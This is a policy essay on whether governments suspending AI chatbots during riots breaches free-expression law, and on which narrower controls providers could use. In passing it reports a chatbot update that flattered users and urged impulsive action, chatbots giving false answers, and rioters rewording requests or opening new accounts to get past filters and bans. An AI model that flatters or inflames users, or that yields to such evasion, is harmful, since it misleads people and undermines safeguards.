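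Governments also tend to treat chatbot answers they dislike as expression. Anzabi reports that a Turkish court, citing public order, blocked access to content from the chatbot Grok in July 2025 after Grok produced answers that the court considered insulting to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A government that blocks answers because of their content will struggle to argue that people lose no information when those answers are unavailable.

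### A tool, a product and one source among many

The main argument against protection is that an AI service is a product, so suspending it is a product recall. A regulator can recall cars with faulty brakes without passing a free-expression test, even though some owners would have driven them to a demonstration.

A printing press is also a product, but a state could not justify seizing every press during a riot on that ground. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* protects the means of disseminating expression as well as the expression itself. La Rue counted computers and software among the things people need to get online.

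This reply needs a limit, or it would also protect cars, paper mills and power stations. A sensible way to set one is to ask what people mainly lose when the state cuts off access. Chatbot users mostly lose answers and text, whereas car owners lose transport. The state can still regulate a chatbot as a product, just as it can make a newspaper repair dangerous wiring in its press room. But if the state closes the press room in the week of an election, a court should ask whether the wiring made the closure necessary.

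An order suspending a whole AI service has to meet the test even if expressive uses are a minority, because it stops them along with the rest. This answers a second objection, that much of what people do with AI, such as sorting spreadsheets, fixing software and planning meals, is not expressive. Much internet use is not expressive either, and La Rue did not exempt disconnections for that reason.

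The government can also point out that search engines, news sites and rival chatbots remain available. The existence of alternatives normally affects whether a restriction is proportionate, not whether there is a restriction at all. Closing one newspaper restricts expression even if its readers can buy another, and the treaty protects people's choice of medium. In Europe, though, the existence of alternatives could defeat a complaint at the outset, as it helped to do in *Boyarov*.

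The harm AI may do to expression is a reason to regulate AI services, but it does not put them outside Article 19(2), which protects information and ideas "of all kinds" and does not require them to be accurate or original. The Council of Europe's note warns of false answers and invented sources, and cites experiments in which AI improved each participant's ideas but made the group's ideas much less varied, by 41% in one case.

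### Which right each use engages

| Use | Example during the riots | Rights engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving information | Asking which streets are safe | Expression (Article 19(2)) |
| Producing expression | Writing a leaflet or translating a speech | Expression, and peaceful assembly (Article 21) if the text helps to organise a protest |
| Private thinking and drafting | Working out who is to blame for the riots, in a chat nobody else will read | Thought (Article 18), opinion (Article 19(1)) and privacy (Article 17), and probably expression |
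| Acting in the world | Having an AI agent pay a bill, run code or control a machine | Usually neither expression nor assembly, unless the act communicates something |

La Rue called freedom of expression an "enabler" of other rights, including assembly. If the gathering outside the police station was meant to be peaceful, stopping the chatbot from helping to write the call to gather restricts both expression and assembly. If the message called on people to burn the station down, Article 21 would not protect it and Article 19(3) would allow the state to restrict it.

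**Private thinking.** This use raises the most difficult question because freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions are absolute. If a suspension interfered with either right, there would be no need for a proportionality test. The argument that it would interfere has some merit. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the OSCE's human rights office, explains that people think in interaction with other people, spaces and information. Someone who spends the night arguing with a chatbot about whether the riots are justified is forming an opinion.

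But the same argument would apply to closing a library for a week, which also removes material that people think with, and it would be odd to call that a violation of an absolute right. The brief lists four possible attributes of freedom of thought, proposed in 2021 by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief. People may keep their thoughts to themselves, and the state may not punish them for their thoughts or alter those thoughts by improper means. The state must also create an environment in which people can think freely. A suspension does not reveal, punish or alter anyone's thoughts. It does make the environment worse, but a duty to provide good conditions for thinking can hardly require every useful service to stay on at all times.

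Two other measures come closer to violating an absolute right. For one, officials looking for rioters might demand records of what users asked, which could expose thoughts those users never meant to share. ODIHR leaves open when such records deserve absolute protection and when the ordinary right to privacy, which the state may limit, is enough.

The government might also secretly tell the provider to slant the chatbot's answers about the riots. This would involve a lack of consent, concealment and an imbalance of power, which are among the signs of improper manipulation that Shaheed suggests. Openly switching the chatbot off may therefore damage freedom of opinion less than leaving it on with hidden instructions.

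Private use may also count as expression, depending on the treaty. The European court did not treat private communication as part of freedom of expression in *Boyarov*, so a European user might have to rely on the right to privacy instead. The ICCPR's wording does not exclude private communication, and a person who asks a question in private is still seeking information.

When an AI agent pays an electricity bill or opens a valve, it communicates nothing. A government could stop agents from controlling machines without restricting expression, as long as people could still use the service to ask questions and write. But some of an agent's actions do communicate, such as publishing a statement that its user has approved or giving the user's money to a protest group's legal fund.

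The Council of Europe's note suggests useful criteria, including whether a person is directing the system and how closely the output follows that person's intentions. An agent that posts its user's own statement easily meets these criteria. If an agent is told only to "help the cause" and then writes and posts ten thousand messages, the case for treating them as its user's expression is much weaker. But these criteria concern the person producing the expression. Readers may still have an interest in receiving the messages, even if no human chose the words.

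People can lose things of value that none of these rights protects. The ICCPR contains no right to property, for example, so a shopkeeper whose AI agent handles all the orders would have to seek compensation under national law or another treaty.

### What UN and regional bodies have said about AI

The joint declaration of October 2025 comes closest to answering this question. It describes AI search, translation and speech-to-text as ways of getting information and taking part in public life. It recommends that states apply the three-part test to any restriction on seeking, receiving or imparting information that they impose "when responding to the risks and challenges posed by AI". Suspending a chatbot during riots would be such a response if the government blamed the chatbot for the violence.

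The signatories did not declare a right to use AI, however, or discuss switching a service off. A government could even quote other parts of the declaration to support a suspension. The signatories asked states not to permit uses of AI that clearly undermine freedom of expression, and wrote that AI which undermines human autonomy intrudes on the absolute right to form opinions. A minister might therefore claim to be protecting people's opinions from a manipulative chatbot. With good evidence of manipulation, that could be a serious argument for acting. But the suspension would also cut off people whom the chatbot had not manipulated, so the minister would still have to justify it under the three-part test that the signatories recommended.

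Other UN statements apply human rights law to AI without addressing suspensions. Irene Khan, then the Special Rapporteur, finished her final report a day before the June 2026 directive. According to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*, she stressed that restrictions on expression must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. At a press conference recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, she said innovation seemed to have no human rights guardrails and called for "smart regulation" by bodies free of political influence. She also warned that states very often regulate to censor. A week later, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on states' duties throughout the life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*.

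Experts' statements do not bind governments, but governments have made similar commitments. Anzabi points to the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which UN member states agreed by consensus to protect expression and access to information when dealing with digital harms. She also cites a 2021 UNESCO recommendation under which any limit on rights in AI policy must meet the requirements of legality, legitimacy and proportionality.

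None of this settles the question as a court ruling would. Most of these statements mainly concern powerful companies and harmful AI content, not governments cutting off access to AI. Still, they consistently treat AI as a means of exercising freedom of expression, which is all the threshold requires.

### American law: code, output and listeners

American courts have considered a related question since the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software almost as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, challenged those controls and helped to establish the principle that "code is speech". In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed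 that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

In June 2026 EFF applied the same principle to the export controls on Anthropic's models, writing that "Freedom of expression requires access to these tools". It accepted that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules, provided they are rational and evenhanded.

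The encryption cases are an imperfect analogy for access to a chatbot. Junger was a law professor who wanted to publish programs so that others could read them, whereas a chatbot's user never sees the model's code or weights. These cases would be more helpful to a developer ordered not to publish an open-weight model. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) gives the chatbot's user a better argument. In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any.

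The best-known ruling on AI output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of them, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by midwesterncitizen, in *When Chatbots Talk*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind that runs a chatbot.)

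This ruling supports opponents of protection less than it seems to, though they often cite it. Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and the case later settled. The Free Speech Center reports that she also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". A government that suspended a chatbot would face the same argument from users. The case was also about compensation for one death, and a court could make a company pay for a dangerous design without letting the government cut off other users' access.

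Free-speech advocates thought the judge should have gone further. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises her analysis as cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls it unfortunate that chatbot output might not be speech.

Legal scholars disagree too. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects AI output because of the rights of the companies that create the models and the people who use them. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with speech rights is communicating when a model produces text. Salib's view is plausible against a company that calls every answer its own speech, but less convincing against a user who has asked for information and wants to read the reply.

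### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) instead protects the use of computers directly. The government may restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This rule applies to restrictions that infringe the rights to property and free expression. The Act's definition of these resources includes software, platforms, services and machine learning, so it almost certainly covers a hosted chatbot.

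The Act has a necessity test like Article 19(3)'s. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. If the governor of Montana ordered a chatbot offline during riots, a court would have to ask whether a milder measure would have worked. But the Act's list of compelling interests is open-ended, whereas Article 19(3) permits only the aims it names. The Act also does not separately require a clear, published law to authorise the restriction. But it links computing to property as well as expression, so the shopkeeper who uses an agent to handle orders might have a stronger claim in Montana than under the ICCPR.

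An early version of the bill would have required shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The final Act requires a risk management policy instead.

The Act binds only state and local government and does not override federal law. It therefore did not protect Montanans from the June 2026 directive, and would not protect them if a president suspended a chatbot during riots.

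New Hampshire legislators considered a similar bill. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported it in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), arguing that the rights to speak and to own property now depend on the right to use technology. The bill did not become law and went to interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). A proposed amendment to the state constitution went further, providing that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed", with no exception for compelling interests. A committee opposed it 17–0, and the state House rejected it in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025).

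## Would suspending AI services reduce violence or deception during unrest?

If using a chatbot counts as expression, the interior minister has to show that suspending it is necessary to protect public order. Even a one-hour suspension fails this test if it prevents no violence, because a measure that does not serve its aim cannot be necessary. The minister would have to prove that a suspension would help, but not that it would end the riots.

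No published study appears to have measured how suspending an AI service affects a riot. The indirect evidence includes reports of what people have done with AI during unrest, research on internet shutdowns, and studies of what happened when AI services went offline for other reasons.

### How people have used AI during unrest

In June 2025 President Trump sent the National Guard and Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs of Guard members sleeping on a floor. The photographs were real, and the San Francisco Chronicle had published them the same day. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) reported that ChatGPT and Grok wrongly dated them to the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. According to PBS, X users relied on these answers to accuse Newsom of posting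 old pictures. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, told Michigan Public (2025) that the episode was an example of AI muddying people's view of current events.

Chatbots also corrected false claims that week. The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles* reports that many of their answers accurately identified fake or out-of-context pictures. Time's *AI Is Spreading—and Countering—L.A. Protest Misinformation* (2025) describes people using AI both to make deepfakes and to debunk them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok had become a popular way to check claims on X despite its mistakes about several crises.

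These are anecdotes. Suspending both chatbots would have prevented the mistake about Newsom's photographs, but also the correct answers. To judge whether people would have been better informed overall, a government would need to know what share of the answers were wrong and have some idea of what the same people would have believed without a chatbot.

Fabricated footage is now common during unrest in Europe. In September, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported a series of such videos. After riots in France in October, people shared pictures of a rioter dressed as the Pink Panther. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that they were made with AI, in several cases by altering old photographs. In November, Lead Stories examined a video of a crowd chanting "Deport" in Gosport, England. Anti-immigration protests had taken place there,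 but the video was fake and was labelled as fake in its caption. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) fact-checked another AI video, of marchers with Union Jacks.

Share counts show that a video spread, but not that anyone believed it or joined a riot because of it. Officials can also blame AI too readily. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that four days after the French riots, President Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the riots but did not identify the images. To suspend a service on this ground, a government would have to identify both the images and the tool that made them.

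There is much less evidence of how protesters and bystanders use AI for themselves, for example to translate a police notice, learn their rights on arrest, plan a march or find a safe way home. They probably do all of these things, since people ordinarily use chatbots for similar tasks. But these chats are private, unlike fake videos, so reporters see far more of the harm than of the help. *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (2026) proposes software agents that would carry protesters' messages during an internet shutdown, but it isn't evidence of what protesters do now.

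### What happened when governments cut the internet

Governments usually justify shutdowns during unrest by arguing that people who cannot communicate cannot organise violence. The best-known challenge to this argument comes from Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak's government cut the internet and mobile networks in the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of unrest. Protests then broke out in many places at once. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, calls his explanation for this the dispersion hypothesis.

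In Hassanpour's model, each person joins a protest once enough of the people around them have joined, and a few would protest regardless. Good communications can keep some people from joining because they are content to follow events from home. Hassanpour thought the shutdown made the unrest worse by affecting people who had been unaware of the protests or uninterested in them, forcing people to meet face to face, and decentralising the rebellion (quoted in Poynter, 2011).

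This account is plausible, but it covers only one day in one country. Organisers had also called for large demonstrations after midday prayers that Friday, 28 January, so the crowds might have grown even if the internet had stayed on.

India has many more cases. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that shutdowns there were associated with increases in violent collective action much more than with increases in peaceful protest. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march takes more communication and coordination than a riot, so people who lose their connection turn to violence instead.

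Officials cut the internet where they expect the worst trouble, so districts with shutdowns would have more riots than other districts even if the shutdowns had no effect. *Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a draft marked as preliminary, gets around this problem by using places that stayed connected by accident. When an Indian district loses its mobile internet, some parts of it still receive a signal from long-range masts in the next district. Officials meant to disconnect these parts for the same reason as the rest of the district, so the two differ mainly in whether they kept their connection.

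Schiller compiled records of more than 500 shutdowns between 2012 and 2022, of which 214 allowed this comparison, and counted protests and riots in the seven days before and after each one. The main comparison excludes Jammu and Kashmir and covers 128 subdistricts that lost their connection and 102 that kept it. Schiller found that shutdowns increased riots. If some rioters travelled to places with a signal, the true increase would be larger than the estimate. But the places that kept a signal had over a third more residents on average, so unrest in the two groups might have developed differently even without the shutdowns.

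Other research suggests the opposite. Ruohonen (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests*, found in a statistical comparison of countries that shutdowns tend to reduce the number of protests. According to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025), images of one protester's killing in July 2024 drew more people into the protests than the many deaths during the later curfew and internet shutdown, when images were harder to share. The curfew makes the shutdown's effect hard to isolate, but cutting the internet may well weaken a protest movement by hiding what the state is doing to it.

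Neither finding would help the minister much. Article 19(3) does not allow a government to restrict expression to hide killings by its own forces, and having fewer protests is a harm if the protests were peaceful. The minister needs evidence of less violence, but the study best designed to detect a reduction found an increase.

Shutdowns do not clearly reduce deception either. Shah (2021) observed life during an Indian shutdown and argued in *(Dis)information Blackouts* that blackouts leave false news in circulation and make it easier for the state to spread its own disinformation. Because the study covers only one case, it can suggest how rumours survive a shutdown but not how often they do.

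These results do not apply directly to chatbots, because people who lose only a chatbot can still message each other and read the news. A suspension is therefore less likely than a shutdown to backfire in the way Hassanpour describes, but also less likely to work.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

The closest anyone has come to an experiment on suspending AI services was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. Italy lost the chatbot overnight while its neighbours kept it, and got it back late that month. The block was unrelated to unrest. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so the episode is a poor guide to how much people depend on AI now.

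Economists studied the ban's effect on programmers because GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, publicly records when each change is made. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported a large drop in output within weeks of the ban. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used a larger sample and found a different result. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then covered all four weeks of the ban.

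| Study | Programmers | Period | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | 8,193, of whom 1,786 were in Italy | Up to five working days after the ban | Software releases fell by about half for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | More than 36,000 | Four working days before and four after | No significant change in overall output; less experienced programmers produced more |
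| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

The 50% figure deserves little weight. On a typical day, only about 2.4% of the programmers published a release (a finished version of a program), so the drop was about 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

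The later studies differ on which programmers the ban hurt. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it gave them faulty code and they could not spot the faults. Bonabi and colleagues found that access raised beginners' productivity the most. They argue that a few days is too short a window, since programmers design, write and test software over weeks. The safest conclusion is that losing one early chatbot reduced programmers' output, probably by a few per cent. These studies measured programmers' work, so they are not evidence of how a suspension would affect rioters.

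People also quickly looked for ways around the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. But people who searched for a VPN did not necessarily use one. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that neither VPNs nor rival AI tools were likely to have changed their results much, which suggests that many programmers went without AI tools.

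### What AI outages add

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages and other disruptions at 30 AI providers and compared it with public records of automated trading on blockchains. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer traders than expected released new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The number was still down by a third two days later but rebounded the next day. Programs already released kept trading as usual.

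Something similar would probably happen if the minister suspended a chatbot. Rioters could no longer use it to write messages or make images, but instructions they had already copied into a group chat would still be there, and a fake video already posted on social media would keep spreading. By the third night of riots, much of the harmful material might already be out of the provider's reach.

A suspension would affect lawful users immediately. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to stop using AI chatbots for four working days. The participants put off some tasks, gave up on others and found ordinary web searches laborious, although a few who asked other people for help found them more useful than a chatbot. The sample was too small to represent a country, and the participants knew when the study would end.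 But delay matters more during a riot than in everyday work, because information such as a warning about a blocked street soon becomes useless.

### Who would switch, and to what

If the minister suspends one chatbot, people can simply open another. If the minister has every major chatbot blocked within the country, people can still reach them with a VPN unless the providers suspend their models worldwide.

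Open-weight models, which no provider can switch off everywhere, are nearly as good as the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The gap is wider for hacking, at six to seven months according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

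For most of what rioters might want, a model a few months old works as well as the latest one. A model from early 2026 can word a call to gather outside a police station just as well. The difference would matter more if the danger were an attack on a power company that only the newest models could help to carry out. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so most people would reach them through a company's servers, which a government could also try to block. But smaller models run on an ordinary laptop and can easily write a leaflet.

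Substitutes therefore make a suspension both less harmful and less useful. If a government argues that a suspension is mild because people can use rival services, it must also account for those services when it claims that the suspension will work.

Ordinary users and attackers may not switch to substitutes at the same rate. Suppose that a million people would use a chatbot on the night it is suspended, including 500 who are planning attacks. If half of the ordinary users and 90% of the attackers find a substitute, the suspension leaves about 500,000 people without help and hinders 50 attackers. If instead 90% of the ordinary users and half of the attackers switch, it leaves about 100,000 people without help and hinders 250 attackers. These numbers are invented, but they show how heavily the case for a suspension depends on which group switches more.

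Attackers are probably more likely than lawful users to switch to another service, since they have a stronger motive. Lawful users may also face obstacles that rioters do not. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. The best counterargument is that some rioters act on impulse. A teenager who gets no answer about petrol bombs may lose interest before trying another app, and even a short delay could prevent a fire. This may be true of some people, but a minister who relied on this argument would need evidence that such people had been using the chatbot.

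### What a government would have to show

A government could use records from several suspects' phones to show that rioters are using a chatbot's instructions to make weapons. It should also show that an ordinary web search would not have been as useful to them. If the aim is to stop deception, officials should identify the false material, show that people are still using the service to produce it, and give some reason to think it is affecting what people do. If the concern is that the chatbot gives false answers about the riots, officials could ask it a few hundred typical questions and publish the share it gets wrong.

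Next, the government should check whether people could easily get the same instructions or images elsewhere. Its staff could spend an hour trying rival chatbots and a downloaded model. If they succeed easily, suspending one service will probably achieve little.

A fall in violence after a suspension would not prove that the suspension worked, because riots usually die down anyway and governments rarely take only one measure. The French government's claim that blocking TikTok helped calm New Caledonia has this weakness, since a state of emergency began a day after the block. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar cities with and without the suspension, using hourly records of fires, injuries and false reports from before and after it began. The choice of where to suspend services would have to be unrelated to how bad the riots were, or the comparison would have the problem Schiller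 tried to avoid.

Suspending a service in some cities as an experiment would restrict expression, but researchers could study accidental outages instead. They could match Wu's registry with records of past riots and check whether violence or fabricated posts fell when a major chatbot went down. Finding no drop would not be conclusive, because an outage lasts only hours and usually leaves rival services running. But most single-service suspensions would leave them running too, so a government that expected a suspension to do more than an outage would have to explain why.

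A minister facing a third night of unrest cannot wait for a study like this, and may reasonably act on incomplete evidence when lives are at stake. That urgency justifies relying on phone records from a few suspects instead of statistics, but it does not justify guessing. A suspension can also endanger lives, because some of the people it cuts off are asking the chatbot how to get home safely.

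## What could a government do short of switching an AI service off?

The least-intrusive requirement fits AI services better than it fits connectivity because an AI provider can act against one account or one kind of request. A government therefore has more alternatives to rule out before it orders a full suspension.

From mildest to harshest, a provider could:

1. add labels and corrections
2. refuse narrow categories of request
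3. suspend named accounts
4. limit how much people can use the service
5. disable one capability
6. restrict a region
7. go back to an earlier model
8. suspend the service completely.

The order is approximate, since a measure that most people barely notice can be severe for a few.

### Labels, corrections and refusals

Labelling text and pictures as AI-generated makes deception harder without removing anything. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains one method. When several words would fit a sentence equally well, a secret key helps determine which one the model picks. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text. Claude also attaches a signed note to the image files it produces. EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026.

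The watermark works poorly on short texts, and a two-line call to gather outside a police station would probably be too short. Completely rewriting a text also removes the watermark. A screenshot of a fake picture would not include the signed note. Labels also do nothing about petrol bomb instructions, which are dangerous because they are accurate.

A provider could add corrections to its answers, for example by telling users that a widely shared video of a police killing is fake. That would not reach people who saw the video on social media and never asked a chatbot about it. Because a government could dictate corrections to spread its own account of the riots, each correction should name its source.

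Refusals deal with dangerous instructions more directly. The provider uses classifiers to block requests for, say, petrol bomb recipes, and everyone else keeps the full service unless their question resembles a forbidden one. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still doesn't reach the most dangerous answers.

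A filter built in a hurry may be very broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August it introduced a retrained classifier that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A filter for questions about petrol bombs would be much narrower and should be quicker to write. But one built overnight at the interior minister's request will probably block some lawful questions, and determined rioters may keep rewording their requests until one gets through.

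### Accounts and usage limits

Providers already suspend many accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures don't show how many of the other bans were mistakes. A student wrongly suspended during the riots loses the whole service, although almost everyone else keeps it.

Suspension also fails if the person opens another account. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the attacker had used a second account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

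A provider can also limit how many requests each person makes. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggest limiting a model's output to slow the production of misinformation. A cap would hinder someone who wanted thousands of fake eyewitness accounts, but not a rioter who needs only one answer about petrol bombs. It would also affect heavy lawful users, such as a newsroom translating police statements all night. In one of the paper's scenarios, the provider exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

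### Capabilities, regions and older models

Chinese AI companies have disabled a single capability during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that the main chatbots planned to stop answering questions about photographs during exam hours in June 2026, while still answering everyday questions. When they did this in 2025, Doubao told users why it was refusing and that the function would return after the exam. The measure was narrow and transparent, but Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that it inadvertently affected some university students.

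If fake pictures are making the riots worse, a provider could turn off image generation for two nights. This would block political cartoons as well as fakes, but people could still ask questions and write. Turning off an AI agent's ability to act on its own would usually restrict expression even less, though a shopkeeper whose agent handles orders might lose money.

A badly designed restriction can lead to a harsher one. In January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, its developer, xAI, limited image generation to paying subscribers. Capacity's *Grok turns off AI image generator for most users* (2026) reports that other users could apparently still edit images, and *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who called the limit "not effective". Indonesia and Malaysia blocked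 Grok that weekend. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that xAI then stopped all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and blocked the generation of such images where they are illegal. These narrower measures were evidently possible when the two governments acted, but xAI had not yet adopted them.

A regional restriction is much harsher if it covers the whole service. During riots, it would cut off people in the affected cities, including those asking which streets are safe, who probably need the chatbot most. Rioters could get around the restriction by using a VPN to appear to be somewhere else.

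Going back to an earlier model works best when a recent update caused the problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update after which ChatGPT flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began withdrawing the update three days later. A provider could do the same if an update made its chatbot encourage angry users to riot. But an earlier model can probably explain how to make petrol bombs just as well, and may have weaker safeguards. Everyone would get a less capable service, although people in the affected cities would lose less than under a regional restriction.

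A full suspension stops every request, although people can switch to another service. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries, breaking the products that depend on a model could lead to deaths.

### What the provider cannot see

All the targeted measures depend on what the provider knows about its users. It can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but even without a VPN the estimate may put a phone in the wrong city. Anthropic is watermarking text worldwide to comply with EU law because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Nationality is also hard to verify, as the June 2026 directive showed.

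A provider also has no direct contact with people who use its model through a business customer. A request from a bank's help desk, for example, may identify the bank but not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that restrictions on a model can also apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that send it requests.

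A business using OpenAI's services can attach a code to each of its users, which lets OpenAI trace suspicious requests to one person without learning who that person is. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend only that person if the code is present, but may suspend the whole organisation if it is missing. *Safety checks* recommends the codes but does not require them. If a rioter made suspicious requests through a charity's advice app that lacked the codes, everyone who relied on the app could lose access.

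More precise targeting also means keeping records that a government could demand. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. A protester who feared arrest might prefer a short outage to having such records kept.

### The graduated framework in the US AI Kill Switch Act

Under subsection (b)(2) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to build the technical capability for a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The framework would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of one of the bill's covered incidents, and the response would have to match how severe and immediate the risk is. A law on unrest could use the same structure to set out a range of measures.

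The bill lists five kinds of measure:

- throttling or otherwise altering the model's speed, users' access or the computing power available to it
- disabling or restricting a capability
- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The backup provision could make a suspension much less harmful. Suppose an ambulance service uses the chatbot to translate emergency calls. If the provider switches the ambulance service to an earlier model before suspending the current one, callers can still get help. This fails if the earlier model has the same fault, or if nobody has checked that the ambulance software works with it, so the provider has to prepare the backup in advance. However, the bill does not require a backup before a system is suspended or shut down.

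The bill's instruction to consider disruption to critical infrastructure would protect the ambulance service better than a resident asking for a safe way home.

Rep. Lieu's office says the bill would "authorize and establish" a graduated response framework, but the text requires the Secretary only to consider one. Companies would have to build blunter controls that can stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. An emergency order "may include" these actions, so the Secretary could apparently order something milder. But a company might be unable to turn off image generation alone at short notice if it had never built a way to do so.

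To satisfy Article 19(3), a law should make the milder controls compulsory and require the government to explain why they would not be enough before it suspends a service.

### Restrictions that nobody notices

Censorship through precise control is also easier to hide than a shutdown, because few users would notice a slightly worse answer to one question in several thousand.

Anthropic briefly restricted its own users in this way. When it released Fable 5, it had the model give weaker answers to some requests about developing frontier AI, without telling the people who asked. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction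 visible. The critics could object because the company had published the policy, whereas a government that ordered secret changes during riots would probably forbid the provider to mention them.

Secretly altering an AI service's answers may harm expression more than openly switching the service off. People who see an error message know to look elsewhere, but someone who asks whether the police have killed anyone has no reason to check an answer that leaves out a death. People also cannot challenge a restriction they don't know about. An outage affects many more people, so a trivial hidden change would not be worse than a week without the service, but a hidden change to answers about what the state is doing during the riots could be.

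A provider can tell users that it has refused a request on government orders without revealing how the filter works. The government could object that open refusals help rioters, who will reword a request as soon as they see it is blocked. But Anthropic tells users when Fable 5 blocks a cybersecurity request, even though attackers could use that information too.

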